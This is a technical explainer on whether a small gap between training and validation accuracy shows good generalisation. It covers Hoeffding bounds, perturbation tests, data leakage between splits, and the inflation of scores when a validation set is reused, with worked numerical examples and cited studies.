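# Does a small gap between training and validation accuracy guarantee good generalisation, and can perturbation tests replace held-out data?

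## What do the generalisation gap and a perturbation test each measure?

In machine learning, developers collect examples, such as photographs, each with a label that names the object shown. Instead of writing out a program's rules, they run a training algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model's answers match the labels. Matching those labels has little value in itself, because the developers already had them. They want correct answers on examples that nobody has labelled. A model's generalisation is its accuracy on new examples from the same source as its training data.

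The usual check compares a model's accuracy on its training data with its accuracy on held-out examples. If the two are close, people tend to conclude that the model will do well on new data. Perturbation tests change something in the input, such as the brightness of a photograph or the names in a maths problem, and measure how much the model's answers change. Many of these tests need no new labels, which makes them attractive as a substitute for held-out examples.

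### Accuracy on new data, and the gap

Learning theory treats each example as a random draw from a probability distribution, a fixed rule for how often each combination of input and label occurs. Training accuracy is the share of training examples the model gets right, and anyone with the training data can calculate it. Accuracy on new data is the probability that the model gets the next random draw right. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that nobody can calculate this probability exactly because nobody knows the distribution. Developers can only estimate accuracy on new data from a sample.

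The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on new data. Rearranging the definition gives an identity on which most of the later argument depends:

accuracy on new data = training accuracy − generalisation gap

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call their version of this identity "tautological, yet important". They write it in terms of risk, the average penalty per example. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. A model with 98% accuracy in training and 91% on new data then has risks of 2% and 9%, so the gap is seven points whether it is measured in accuracy or risk. The identity matters because a developer who knows only the gap cannot work out how well the model does on new data. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) counts a model as generalising when its training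 error and its gap are both small.

"Generalization error" has two meanings. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David (2014), it means the error rate on new data. Hardt and Recht use it for the generalisation gap, as does *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025). A small reported generalisation error may therefore mean that a model is accurate on new data, or only that its training and validation accuracies are close.

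### What held-out data can establish

Held-out data are labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to estimate accuracy on new examples. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the split into training and test data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Most developers split the data three ways. They fit the model to a training set, compare candidate models and settings on a validation set, and measure the chosen model once on a test set. Data are fresh if neither the model nor its developers have used them in any way. When examples are scarce, developers can use k-fold cross-validation, which uses every example for both training and evaluation. They cut the data into k parts, train k times with a different part left out each time, and average the accuracies on the left-out parts.

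*Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner, 2022) gives typical figures for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network, trained on 45,000 images with several standard measures against overfitting (fitting the training data at the expense of new data), reached 98.65% accuracy on its training set and 91.70% on 5,000 validation images, a gap of 6.95 points. It scored 91.50% on the separate test set, which would make the gap 7.15 points. A larger network, trained on only 5,000 images without those measures, correctly classified every training image and 45.80% of the validation images.

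Held-out accuracy is an unbiased estimate of a finished model's accuracy on new data, provided the held-out examples played no part in producing the model and are random draws from the same distribution as the new data. If each example scores 1 when the model gets it right and 0 when it doesn't, the expected value of each score is the model's accuracy on new data. Held-out accuracy is the average of these scores, so it has the same expected value. A single test set may give an estimate that is too high or too low, but these errors average to zero over all the test sets that could have been drawn.

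A single test set can still be lucky or unlucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far. For a test set of n examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\text{measured accuracy} - \text{accuracy on new data}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the right-hand side is √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or how it was trained, so a network with a billion weights needs no larger test set than a tiny network does.

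Hoeffding's bound gives a wide margin because it has to hold whatever the true accuracy is. The number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, whose spread depends on the accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard deviation of the accuracy measured on 10,000 examples is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 points, and the usual 95% margin of 1.96 standard deviations is about 0.6 points. So a developer who measures 90.0% on 10,000 examples can put the true accuracy between roughly 89.4% and 90.6% by the binomial approximation, and between 88.6% and 91.4% by Hoeffding's bound. The binomial margin is widest at 50% accuracy, where it is about one point.

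Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* puts the number of examples needed for a one-point margin at 10,000 by the approximation and roughly 15,000 by Hoeffding's inequality. The 15,000 guards against error in one direction only, and guarding against both takes about 18,400. By either method, halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The exception is a model that makes no mistakes on the test set. Hardt and Recht show that the upper bound on its true error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of test examples. A perfect score on 10,000 examples puts the true error rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

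The estimated gap has the same margin of error as held-out accuracy, because training accuracy is counted exactly. The two estimates, 6.95 and 7.15, differ by 0.2 points, which is well within the margin for 5,000 images. At 90% accuracy, 10,000 examples are too few to distinguish a gap of a third of a point from no gap.

All of this assumes that the model is independent of the held-out examples, which becomes less true as developers repeatedly consult the same validation set. It also assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, which is false under distribution shift.

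Training data cannot replace held-out data in Hoeffding's formula, as Nagarajan (2021) explains in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*. For any model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that only rare datasets make the model look much better than it is, but it does not identify those datasets. Training selects the model using the dataset, and the inequality does not rule out that it selects, every time, a model for which that dataset is one of the rare misleading ones.

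Real networks can come close to this worst case. Hardt and Recht describe an experiment in which Inception, a standard network, is trained on CIFAR-10 with all the training labels replaced by random ones. Its training loss still falls to zero, while its test error rises to 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Theorists have repaired the argument by bounding the gap for every model in a class at once, but for deep networks these bounds can require an impractical number of examples, perhaps trillions by Dive into Deep Learning's estimate.

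Held-out data cost money to label, and as Nagarajan remarks, a developer who had more labelled data would rather train on them. Held-out accuracy also shows only that a model does well on unseen data, without explaining why.

### What a perturbation test changes

A perturbation test deliberately changes inputs, weights, training data or test questions to see how much the model's answers or accuracy change. It compares results before and after the change, often on the same examples, whereas the generalisation gap is the difference in performance between examples the model trained on and examples it did not. Any inference from one to the other needs a separate argument.

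The most familiar perturbations are changes to inputs. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, defines a label-preserving perturbation set as a finite collection of changes that leave the correct answer unchanged. Its examples include crops, slight rotations, shifts in brightness and masks over background regions. Because the original labels still apply, accuracy on the altered inputs can be measured without new labelled examples. The paper describes its changes as label-preserving by construction, which is slightly too strong, since its masks cover regions that are only "unlikely to contain the answer".

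Some perturbation tests need no labels because they compare the model's predictions before and after a change to the input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, uses invariance tests, in which swapping one place name for another in a review, or adding a typo, should not change the model's prediction of whether the review is favourable. In a directional test, the change should move the prediction in a known direction. Adversarial changes, which shift each pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the model's error, do use labels, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues take them from the training set.

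A perturbation test can also change the weights. The tester adds small random numbers to them and compares the perturbed network's outputs with the original's. Any inputs will work, including the training inputs. Labels are needed only if the tester also wants to measure accuracy, and the existing training labels are enough for that.

Altering the training examples requires retraining the model. Hardt and Recht distinguish three versions: leaving one example out, corrupting it, or replacing it with another draw from the distribution. The first two need no new data. Replacement strictly requires a fresh labelled example for every swap, although a developer can set aside some of the existing data for this.

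A perturbation test can also alter only the training labels. In the version that *Empirical Comparison between Cross-Validation and Mutation-Validation in Model Selection* (2023) examines, the tester swaps a chosen share of the labels in a two-class problem, trains a second model on the result, and compares the two models' accuracies on the original and altered training data. *TPV* (2025) does not use true labels. It adds noise to a trained network's outputs, trains copies of the network to match the noisy outputs, and measures how much the copies' predictions vary. Neither method needs new labelled examples.

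*Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) rejects flipping labels in the validation set and adds noise to the validation inputs instead. Flipping labels can distort the comparison between models. Suppose two models score 90% and 60% on a two-class problem, and the tester flips a random tenth of the validation labels. Each flip makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so the expected scores become 82% and 58%. The stronger model loses eight points and the weaker one loses two, though neither model has changed. In a small validation set, an unlucky choice of flips can even reverse the order of two close models.

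The random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A developer can change the seed, train again on the same data, and count how often the two models disagree. Nagarajan uses disagreement between trained models on unlabelled data to estimate the generalisation gap, and reports remarkable precision. This method needs no labels, but it still needs inputs that the models were not trained on.

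Testers of language models often rewrite the test questions. *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) mentions tests that replace real nouns with fictional ones and tests that insert related but irrelevant sentences. This rewording doesn't change the answer, so the old answer key still works. But if a question about 12 loaves at 3 euros each becomes a question about 15 loaves, the answer changes from 36 to 45 euros, and someone has to supply the new one, by hand or with a formula that computes it for every variant. Changing the numbers therefore produces new labelled examples, though they closely resemble the old ones.

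### The memoriser

*Understanding Machine Learning* gives a simple example of a model that predicts whether a papaya is tasty. The model returns the recorded label for any papaya in its training data and "not tasty" for every other papaya. It makes no training errors, but if half of all papayas are tasty, it is wrong half the time on new ones.

A similar example is the memoriser, a model that stores its whole training set and gives any input the label of the nearest stored input. If the training inputs are all different and a coin flip assigns each one to one of two classes, the memoriser is 100% accurate on its training data, because the nearest stored input to a training input is that input itself. Its accuracy on new data is 50%, because each correct label there is another, independent coin flip.

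## Does a small gap mean that a model is good?

The memoriser has a gap of 50 points, and any developer who measured it would discard the model. But a small gap does not show that a model is good, although many people infer that it does. A model that has learnt almost nothing can have a gap of zero, while some accurate image classifiers have gaps of more than ten points.

### Three models

In a two-class problem with half of the data in each class, one model might classify 62% of its training examples and 61% of its validation examples correctly, a gap of one point. Another might get 100% and 94%, a gap of six points. A developer who chose the model with the smaller gap would get 39 mistakes on every hundred new examples instead of six.

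The 62% model underfits: it is too crude to capture the pattern in its own training data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) splits a model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class, which is the set of models that the training algorithm could have returned. Estimation error is the extra error of the model it did return. The classical theorems guarantee a small gap when the class has limited flexibility, and the guarantee gets stronger as the flexibility shrinks, but they put no limit on approximation error. A developer can therefore usually shrink the gap by picking a cruder kind of model, such as a straight line where the true boundary between the classes is a circle.

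If 5% of patients have a disease, a model that answers "healthy" for everyone scores 95% on the training data and, apart from sampling error, 95% on the validation data. But it never finds a sick patient. The gap is tiny because training only involved selecting one of two constant answers, and with so few options the training data estimate accuracy almost as well as held-out data would.

High held-out accuracy doesn't make this model good either. A hospital would prefer a classifier that finds 80% of the sick patients and wrongly flags 6% of the healthy ones, even though its accuracy is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 94% = 93.3%, which is lower than the constant predictor's, and its gap is probably larger. Reporting accuracy separately for each class reveals the problem, because the constant predictor gets 100% of the healthy patients right and 0% of the sick ones.

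### Perfect accuracy on the training data

Ten years ago, the other model's 100% accuracy on its training data would have looked like a bad sign. Real data contain noise, so people reasoned that a model that gets every training example right must have fitted the noise too and would do worse on new examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) did much to end that belief. It reports the random-label experiment that Hardt and Recht describe.

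They trained each network on the true labels and on random ones. Since random labels leave nothing to learn, they expected training to stall or slow down a great deal. It slowed only by a small constant factor, with no change to the training settings. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Regularisers are measures against overfitting. The ones used here were random cropping of the images, a penalty on large weights and, on ImageNet, dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step.

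| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10, with regularisers | true | 100.0% | 89.05% | 10.95 |
| Inception, CIFAR-10, without | true | 100.0% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Inception, CIFAR-10, without | random | 100.0% | 9.78% | 90.22 |
| Small fully connected network, CIFAR-10, without | true | 100.0% | 50.51% | 49.49 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet, with regularisers | true | 92.18% | 77.84% | 14.34 |
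| Inception V3, ImageNet, without | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 95.09 |

The unregularised Inception network fits its CIFAR-10 training set perfectly in both runs, so a model that fits its training data perfectly may generalise well or not at all.

Because the network could fit random labels, we know that training can reach more than just sensible models, and that the network is not less flexible than its 1.6 million weights suggest. The results on true labels alone could not have shown this. The network could even fit images made of random pixels. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to chance. The networks had learned the remaining signal while memorising the noise.

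Deep networks aren't special in this respect. The same paper describes a kernel method, an older and mathematically simpler kind of model, fitted exactly to the training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The model misclassified 1.2% of the test digits, and adding regularisation did not help.

This contradicted the intuition that very flexible models would do badly, but it didn't refute a theorem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, classical theory requires limited flexibility only to guarantee a small gap whatever the distribution. A very flexible model can still do well on a particular distribution without that guarantee, and researchers had seen examples decades earlier.

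If a model fits its training data perfectly, its training accuracy is 100%, so the gap equals its error rate on the validation data. Ranking such models by gap therefore gives the same order as ranking them by validation accuracy. The two rankings can differ when a developer also compares models that fit the training data less well.

Label noise makes that comparison especially unfair. Suppose 5% of labels are unpredictable, so that even the best possible classifier is wrong on 5% of new examples. That classifier is also wrong on about 5% of the training examples, so its gap is about zero. A model that matches every training label has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 5%, so its gap is at least five points however much data it trains on. On such a problem, the model with 100% training accuracy and 94% validation accuracy would be within one point of the best achievable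 accuracy, despite its six-point gap.

Models of this kind are often the best available, so large gaps are common near the top of the rankings. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe double descent, a pattern that Belkin and co-workers reported in 2019 for neural networks, decision trees and ensembles. As models grow more flexible, test error first falls, then rises as they approach the point where they can just fit every training example. Beyond that point it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Good performance beyond that point is called "benign overfitting", or benign interpolation. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of the random-label paper, treats fitting every example, including noisy ones, as compatible with generalisation. Researchers still dispute why training tends to find the good models among the many that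 fit perfectly.

### Leakage between the splits

The validation figures so far have been reliable, but leakage often makes such figures misleading. Leakage occurs when information about the held-out examples gets into training. The simplest way for this to happen is for the same example, or a close copy, to appear in both the training and held-out sets.

The memoriser shows how bad this can get. Suppose 90% of its validation items are near-copies of training items, with the same labels. It gets all of those right, and half of the remaining 10%. Its validation accuracy is

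0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

and its gap is five points, where the true gap is 50. A model that has learnt nothing now looks slightly better than the honest 94% model. More generally, overlap raises validation accuracy by the share of copied items times the difference between the model's accuracy on copies and on genuinely new items. For the memoriser that is 0.9 × 50 = 45 points.

Overlap in standard benchmarks is usually smaller. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for it in CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. They trained a small network, used it to find the most similar training image for each test image, and checked the pairs by eye. Of the 10,000 test images in each dataset, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training set. (Their headline figures of 3.3% and 10% also count duplicates within the test set.) ResNet-110, a standard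 network, had error rates of 0% and 2.9% on the duplicated images, against 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets. When they replaced the duplicates with new images, the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, and the ranking of the networks barely changed.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used a broader definition of near-duplicates, images of the same object in the same pose, and counted about 800 in the CIFAR-10 test set. But they calculated that these raised accuracy by only about 0.6 points, because the classifiers were right on more than 90% of the other images.

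The damage depends on the model as well as on the overlap. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) copied a random 20% of the test rows into the training data of eight small tabular datasets. This raised AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, by 1.52 points on average. The rise was 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression, which is too rigid to store individual rows. Several of the datasets were so easy that the scores had little room to rise. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found the same pattern across some 2,000 datasets. Of the six kinds of model tested, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, which resemble the memoriser, were the most affected. In both studies another textbook error, rescaling all the data before splitting them, made almost no difference. Rescaling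 uses only the averages and spreads of the inputs, which a few extra rows hardly change, and it reveals no labels.

Leakage can occur even when the training and validation sets share no identical examples. In medical data, several examples often come from one person, and if that person appears in both sets, a model can score well by recognising them. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers that classify people as schizophrenic or healthy from recordings of brain activity, and found leakage in 61. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for analyses without it. Those analyses differ in other ways too, so they also ran the same methods with and without leakage on three public datasets.

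One dataset had twelve-minute recordings from 14 patients and 14 healthy people. Racz and Csukly cut the recordings into ten-second segments and trained an ensemble of decision trees. When they split the segments at random, so that each person's segments fell on both sides, accuracy was 97.5%. When they kept each person's segments together, it was 64.7%. Training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap with the random split was at most 2.5 points, and a developer looking only at that gap would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The accuracy of a large model pretrained on thousands of hours of recordings also fell on this dataset, from 98.3% with the random split to 73.1% when each person's segments were kept together.

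Overlap as high as the memoriser's 90% does occur in real benchmarks. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, checked benchmarks for models that answer questions about scanned tissue slides. One widely used training collection contained between 83% and 100% of the patients in each of four test sets, and the 83% was for its own official test set. Two slides from one patient are less alike than two copies of a photograph, so the inflation should be smaller than the memoriser's 45 points. But slides from the same patient can still look very similar to a model. With one standard encoder, a network that turns each slide into a list of numbers, their average similarity was about 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical direction, against 0.23 for slides from different hospitals. Splitting by patient would not remove all the leakage.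 Another benchmark had no patients in common between training and test data, but every test patient came from a hospital that was also in the training data, with the same stains and scanners.

Similar clusters occur in chemistry data. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* reports that, for models that predict how strongly a drug-like molecule binds to a protein, nearly half of the training examples belonged to clusters of similar ones. A random split puts examples from the same cluster in both the training and validation sets, which inflates the validation results.

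The widest survey of such errors is Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). It collects papers that document leakage, which together cover 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The 2022 preprint gave 329 papers, and both numbers are still cited. By May 2024, the running list that Kapoor and Narayanan keep at Princeton University had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. It includes cases of duplicates across the split in autism diagnostics, toxicology, radiology and dermatology. Many of the other entries are more basic errors, where there was no separate test set at all.

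These counts do not give a rate, because the list contains only papers that somebody had already checked. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, by the survey's authors, suggests that about 650 is a vast underestimate. Leakage has also changed scientific conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed studies of civil war in which complex models appeared to beat logistic regression by a wide margin, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

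For language models, the equivalent of a duplicate is a benchmark question that appears in the training text, which raises separate problems. For ordinary datasets, researchers can deal with duplicates with little effort by assigning whole patients, sites or clusters to either the training or the validation set before doing anything else, then finding the nearest training example to each validation item. If accuracy is much higher on the items with a close neighbour, the gap probably understates how much accuracy would drop on new data.

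### Errors in measuring the gap

A more common mistake than leakage is to measure training accuracy under harder conditions than validation accuracy. Developers often read the training accuracy off the progress display while the model trains, when dropout switches off part of the network and the images are randomly cropped and recoloured. Validation uses the whole network and unaltered images. The documentation of Keras, a software library for neural networks, gives this difference as one reason why training loss can be much higher than test loss. Another is that Keras averages the training loss over a full pass through the data, during which the model is improving, but computes the test loss with the model at the end of the pass.

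Suppose a network gets 90% of its training images right under training conditions and 90% of the validation images, but 99% of the unaltered training images with dropout off. The accuracies displayed during training show no gap, but the real gap is nine points. The validation accuracy is still correct, but the developer will misjudge what to do next, because they will think the model is too weak when it is fitting its training data far better than new data. Running the finished model over the unaltered training set with dropout off gives the right training accuracy.

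The margin of error on a small validation set can also be larger than the gap. With 100 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the margin is about six points either way, so a true gap of five points could be measured as anything from minus one to 11 points. Accuracy on a rare class is even harder to estimate. A validation set of 200 patients in which 5% are sick contains about ten sick patients, and each one the model misses lowers its accuracy on that class by ten points.

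Cross-validation is less reliable than its confidence interval implies. For each of three kinds of model, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation on more than 1,700 datasets and checked the usual 95% confidence interval against a separate held-out half of the data. The interval contained the held-out result about 55% of the time. The usual formula treats the five scores as independent, but the five models share most of their training data.

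### What a developer can conclude from a small gap

A small gap means that training accuracy only slightly overstates accuracy on new data, provided that the validation set is large, previously unused, drawn from the same distribution as the new data, and free of examples related to the training examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this with a phrase from Belkin, "what you see is what you get". The model with 62% training accuracy and 61% validation accuracy is about as good as its training score suggests, which is not very good.

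If the training algorithm has found the best fit in its class, a small gap also limits how much more data can help. Suppose the 62% model was trained on 10,000 examples, and let B be the model in the same class with the highest accuracy on new data. B scores at most 62% on the training data, since no model in the class does better. B depends on the distribution and not on the particular training examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 95% confidence, B's accuracy on new data is at most 1.4 points above its training accuracy, or 63.4%. The trained model, at 61%, is therefore within about 2.4 points of B. Even ten times as much data would improve accuracy by at most those 2.4 points, and a larger improvement would need a more flexible class or more informative inputs.

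For the model with 100% training accuracy and 94% validation accuracy, the same argument gives only an upper limit of 100% on B's accuracy, so more data may still help a lot.

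## Does a validation set stay reliable after repeated use, and can perturbed copies of it show the wear?

A developer typically trains dozens or hundreds of models, scores them all on the same validation set and keeps the one with the highest score. That score overstates the model's accuracy on new data, even if the validation set comes from the same distribution as the new data and shares no examples with the training data.

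### The best of many scores

Suppose a developer trains 100 models that each get 80% of new examples right, with independent mistakes, and scores them all on the same 1,000 validation items. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best score is therefore about 80 + 2.5 × 1.26 = 83.2%, although the model with that score is no better than the other 99.

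Each of the 100 scores is an unbiased estimate, but choosing the one that luck raised most introduces selection bias. This bias also shrinks the measured generalisation gap. If all the models have 86% training accuracy, the true gap is six points, but the winner's measured gap is less than three. A developer can therefore halve the apparent gap by training more models and reporting the best, without any real improvement.

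The inflation grows slowly with the number of models, from about two points for the best of 10 to about four for the best of 1,000. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of validation items, so with 10,000 items the best of 100 is inflated by only one point. It also shrinks when the models differ in quality. If one model's true accuracy is 85% and the others' is 80%, the better model usually scores highest because it is more accurate, and its score is inflated only slightly.

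Hoeffding's inequality can cover this situation if it allows for the chance that any of the k scores is misleading. The margin that holds for all k models at once is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 validation items and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between a model's validation accuracy and its true accuracy to 4.3 percentage points. For 100 models chosen without using the validation set, the limit that covers all of them at once is 6.4 points. If all 100 have a true accuracy of 80%, the one with the highest validation score has an expected score of 80% on a separate test set, even if its validation score was higher.

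### Building the next model on the last score

The formula assumes that the developer fixed all k models before seeing any scores. In practice, developers use the scores to decide what to try next, which is called adaptive reuse. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compare the two cases in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. For models fixed in advance, the error of the scores is on the order of √(log k / n). A simple adaptive strategy can raise it to the order of √(k/n), which is far larger when k is large.

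A strategy that resembles the common practice of combining the best-scoring models can raise validation accuracy without improving accuracy on new data. In a task where every label is a coin flip, no model can be right on more than 50% of new examples. Suppose a developer scores 100 random guessers on 1,000 validation items and reverses all the answers of those that score below 50%, which is about half of them. The guessers then average about 51.3% on the validation set. When the developer lets them vote on every item, their small advantages add up, and the vote scores about 60% on the validation set, compared with about 54% for the best single guesser. With 1,000 guessers, the vote scores about 79% and the best single guesser about 55%. The accuracy of the vote on new data is still 50%.

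Each score gave the developer a little information about the validation labels, and the vote combined all of it in one model, so the developer had in effect trained on the validation set.

The worst-case guarantee therefore weakens. With 1,000 items, a score can take 1,001 values, and each might have led the developer to a different next model. The hundredth model could then be any of up to 1,001⁹⁹ models, and the formula has to cover them all. The margin grows to 59 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing.

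In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and co-workers published a remedy called the reusable holdout. The developer never sees the held-out data and submits each model to a program that compares its training accuracy with its held-out accuracy. If the two are close, the program returns only the training accuracy. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy with a little random noise added. The developer learns almost nothing about the held-out labels except when a model has overfitted. According to Mania and colleagues, mechanisms of this kind support quadratically more queries than the ordinary method in the worst case. For k = 100 models and n = 1,000 items, the order of the error falls from √(k/n) ≈ 0.32 to about 0.10, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the protocol only works if everyone follows it, and nobody can impose it on a public benchmark whose labels thousands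 of people have already downloaded.

### What years of reuse did to benchmarks

By the late 2010s, researchers had spent years choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, and the theory gave good reason to distrust those scores. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for a broad range of models. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested more models and reported drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

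The pattern of these drops doesn't match the damage that the theory predicts. If reuse had caused them, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had the longest history of test scores to learn from. Instead, the models with the highest original accuracy tended to lose the least, and the ranking barely changed. A plot of new accuracy against old lay close to a straight line, with a slope of 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, then, two models that were five points apart on the old test set were about 8.5 points apart on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drops came from slightly harder new images, a form of distribution shift, and not from adaptive reuse.

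A replication like this cannot fully separate the two causes, because any new collection differs a little from the old one. Competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning website, allow a cleaner comparison. The organisers shuffle each test set and divide it into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which items are in which part, and they see only their public score until the competition ends, when the private score decides the winner. Reuse can inflate the public score but not the private one, and if the split is random, both parts have the same distribution.

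Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, analysed 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, focusing on the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, a line fitted through the public and private accuracies of all submissions lay close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. The organisers of the exception, a contest to recognise floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, confirmed that their split was not random.

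Roelofs and colleagues examined the best 10% of submissions separately because these are more likely to have adapted to the public score. Two more competitions stood out, one with a public test set of only 90 items and another with about 4,000 test items from just seven people, which made the effective sample much smaller. Among the four competitions with the most submissions, only in an insurance contest did the top submissions score higher on the public set than on the private one, by about one point. With 59,657 public and 139,199 private items and accuracies around 55%, chance would produce a difference with a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, so the one-point gap is probably a real but small effect.

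They also calculated how often a random split of each submission's mistakes would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Large differences were more common than chance predicts in most of the four largest contests, and most common among the top 10% of submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but the counts are hard to interpret because many submissions came from similar models. The effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Contestants know that the private score decides the prize, which gives them a reason to be careful that benchmark researchers lack.

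Mania and colleagues suggested that the damage is so limited because different models tend to get the same images right and wrong. They took 66 ImageNet classifiers and measured, for each of the 2,145 pairs, how often both were right or both were wrong on the same image. This happened for 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models made mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so the choice among them makes no difference on nearly a third of the test set.

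Picking the best of many models inflates its validation score less when the models tend to get the same items right and wrong. Two models agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If the 100 models with 80% accuracy agreed on 85% of items, instead of the 68% that independence implies, the inflation of the best score would fall from 3.2 points to about 2.2. At 97.5% agreement it would be about 0.9. Mania and colleagues found agreement that high with DARTS, an automatic search for network designs that uses earlier results to choose later candidates. Twenty randomly chosen candidates averaged 96.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% agreement.

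They also calculated how many models, fixed in advance, one could score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The ordinary bound allows 257,397 models, and taking the similarity between models into account multiplies this by about four. The number rises to about 100 million if one also assumes that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent. So choosing the best of a fixed list was never a great danger for a test set of this size. The argument is less complete for adaptive reuse, because the theorem requires similarity among all the models the developer might have built, and the experiments could only measure it among models that were actually built.

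Other factors probably contribute. Mania and colleagues mention work by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showing that the guarantees improve if researchers respond only to results that beat the previous best. They also cite evidence that overfitting to a test set is harder when a problem has many classes, as ImageNet does.

Kaggle's staff now treat the question of reuse as largely settled. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) write that they were "deeply surprised" by how little harm reuse had done. They consider leakage and contamination (test questions appearing in training data) a much greater threat to evaluations of language models.

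### Tuning on small datasets

Many datasets are smaller than ImageNet, and on small ones the search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the developer chooses before training) can do more harm. But an inflated score doesn't always lead to a bad choice. In the example with 100 equally good models, the best score was three points too high, but the developer lost nothing by picking that model.

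*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) separates the two problems. It tracks the current leader of a search, the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning occurs when the current leader has a higher test error than an earlier leader. Relative overtuning is this increase divided by the largest improvement in test error that any leader achieved over the first configuration. Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 20% and a later leader reaches 15%. If the search ends with a configuration at 16%, it has lost one of the five points it gained, and the relative overtuning is 0.2. If it ends at 21%, the value is 1.2. The paper calls overtuning severe when the value exceeds 1, which means the final configuration has a higher test error than the first.

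They re-analysed seven published collections of searches, covering many datasets and kinds of model. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, about 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10% had severe overtuning. These shares leave out the 38.5% of all runs in which searching improved the test result by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by such a small gain gives meaningless values. Results also varied widely between collections. One collection of neural-network searches showed almost no overtuning, while two collections on tabular data showed it in more than half of the runs, with severe cases in over 15%.

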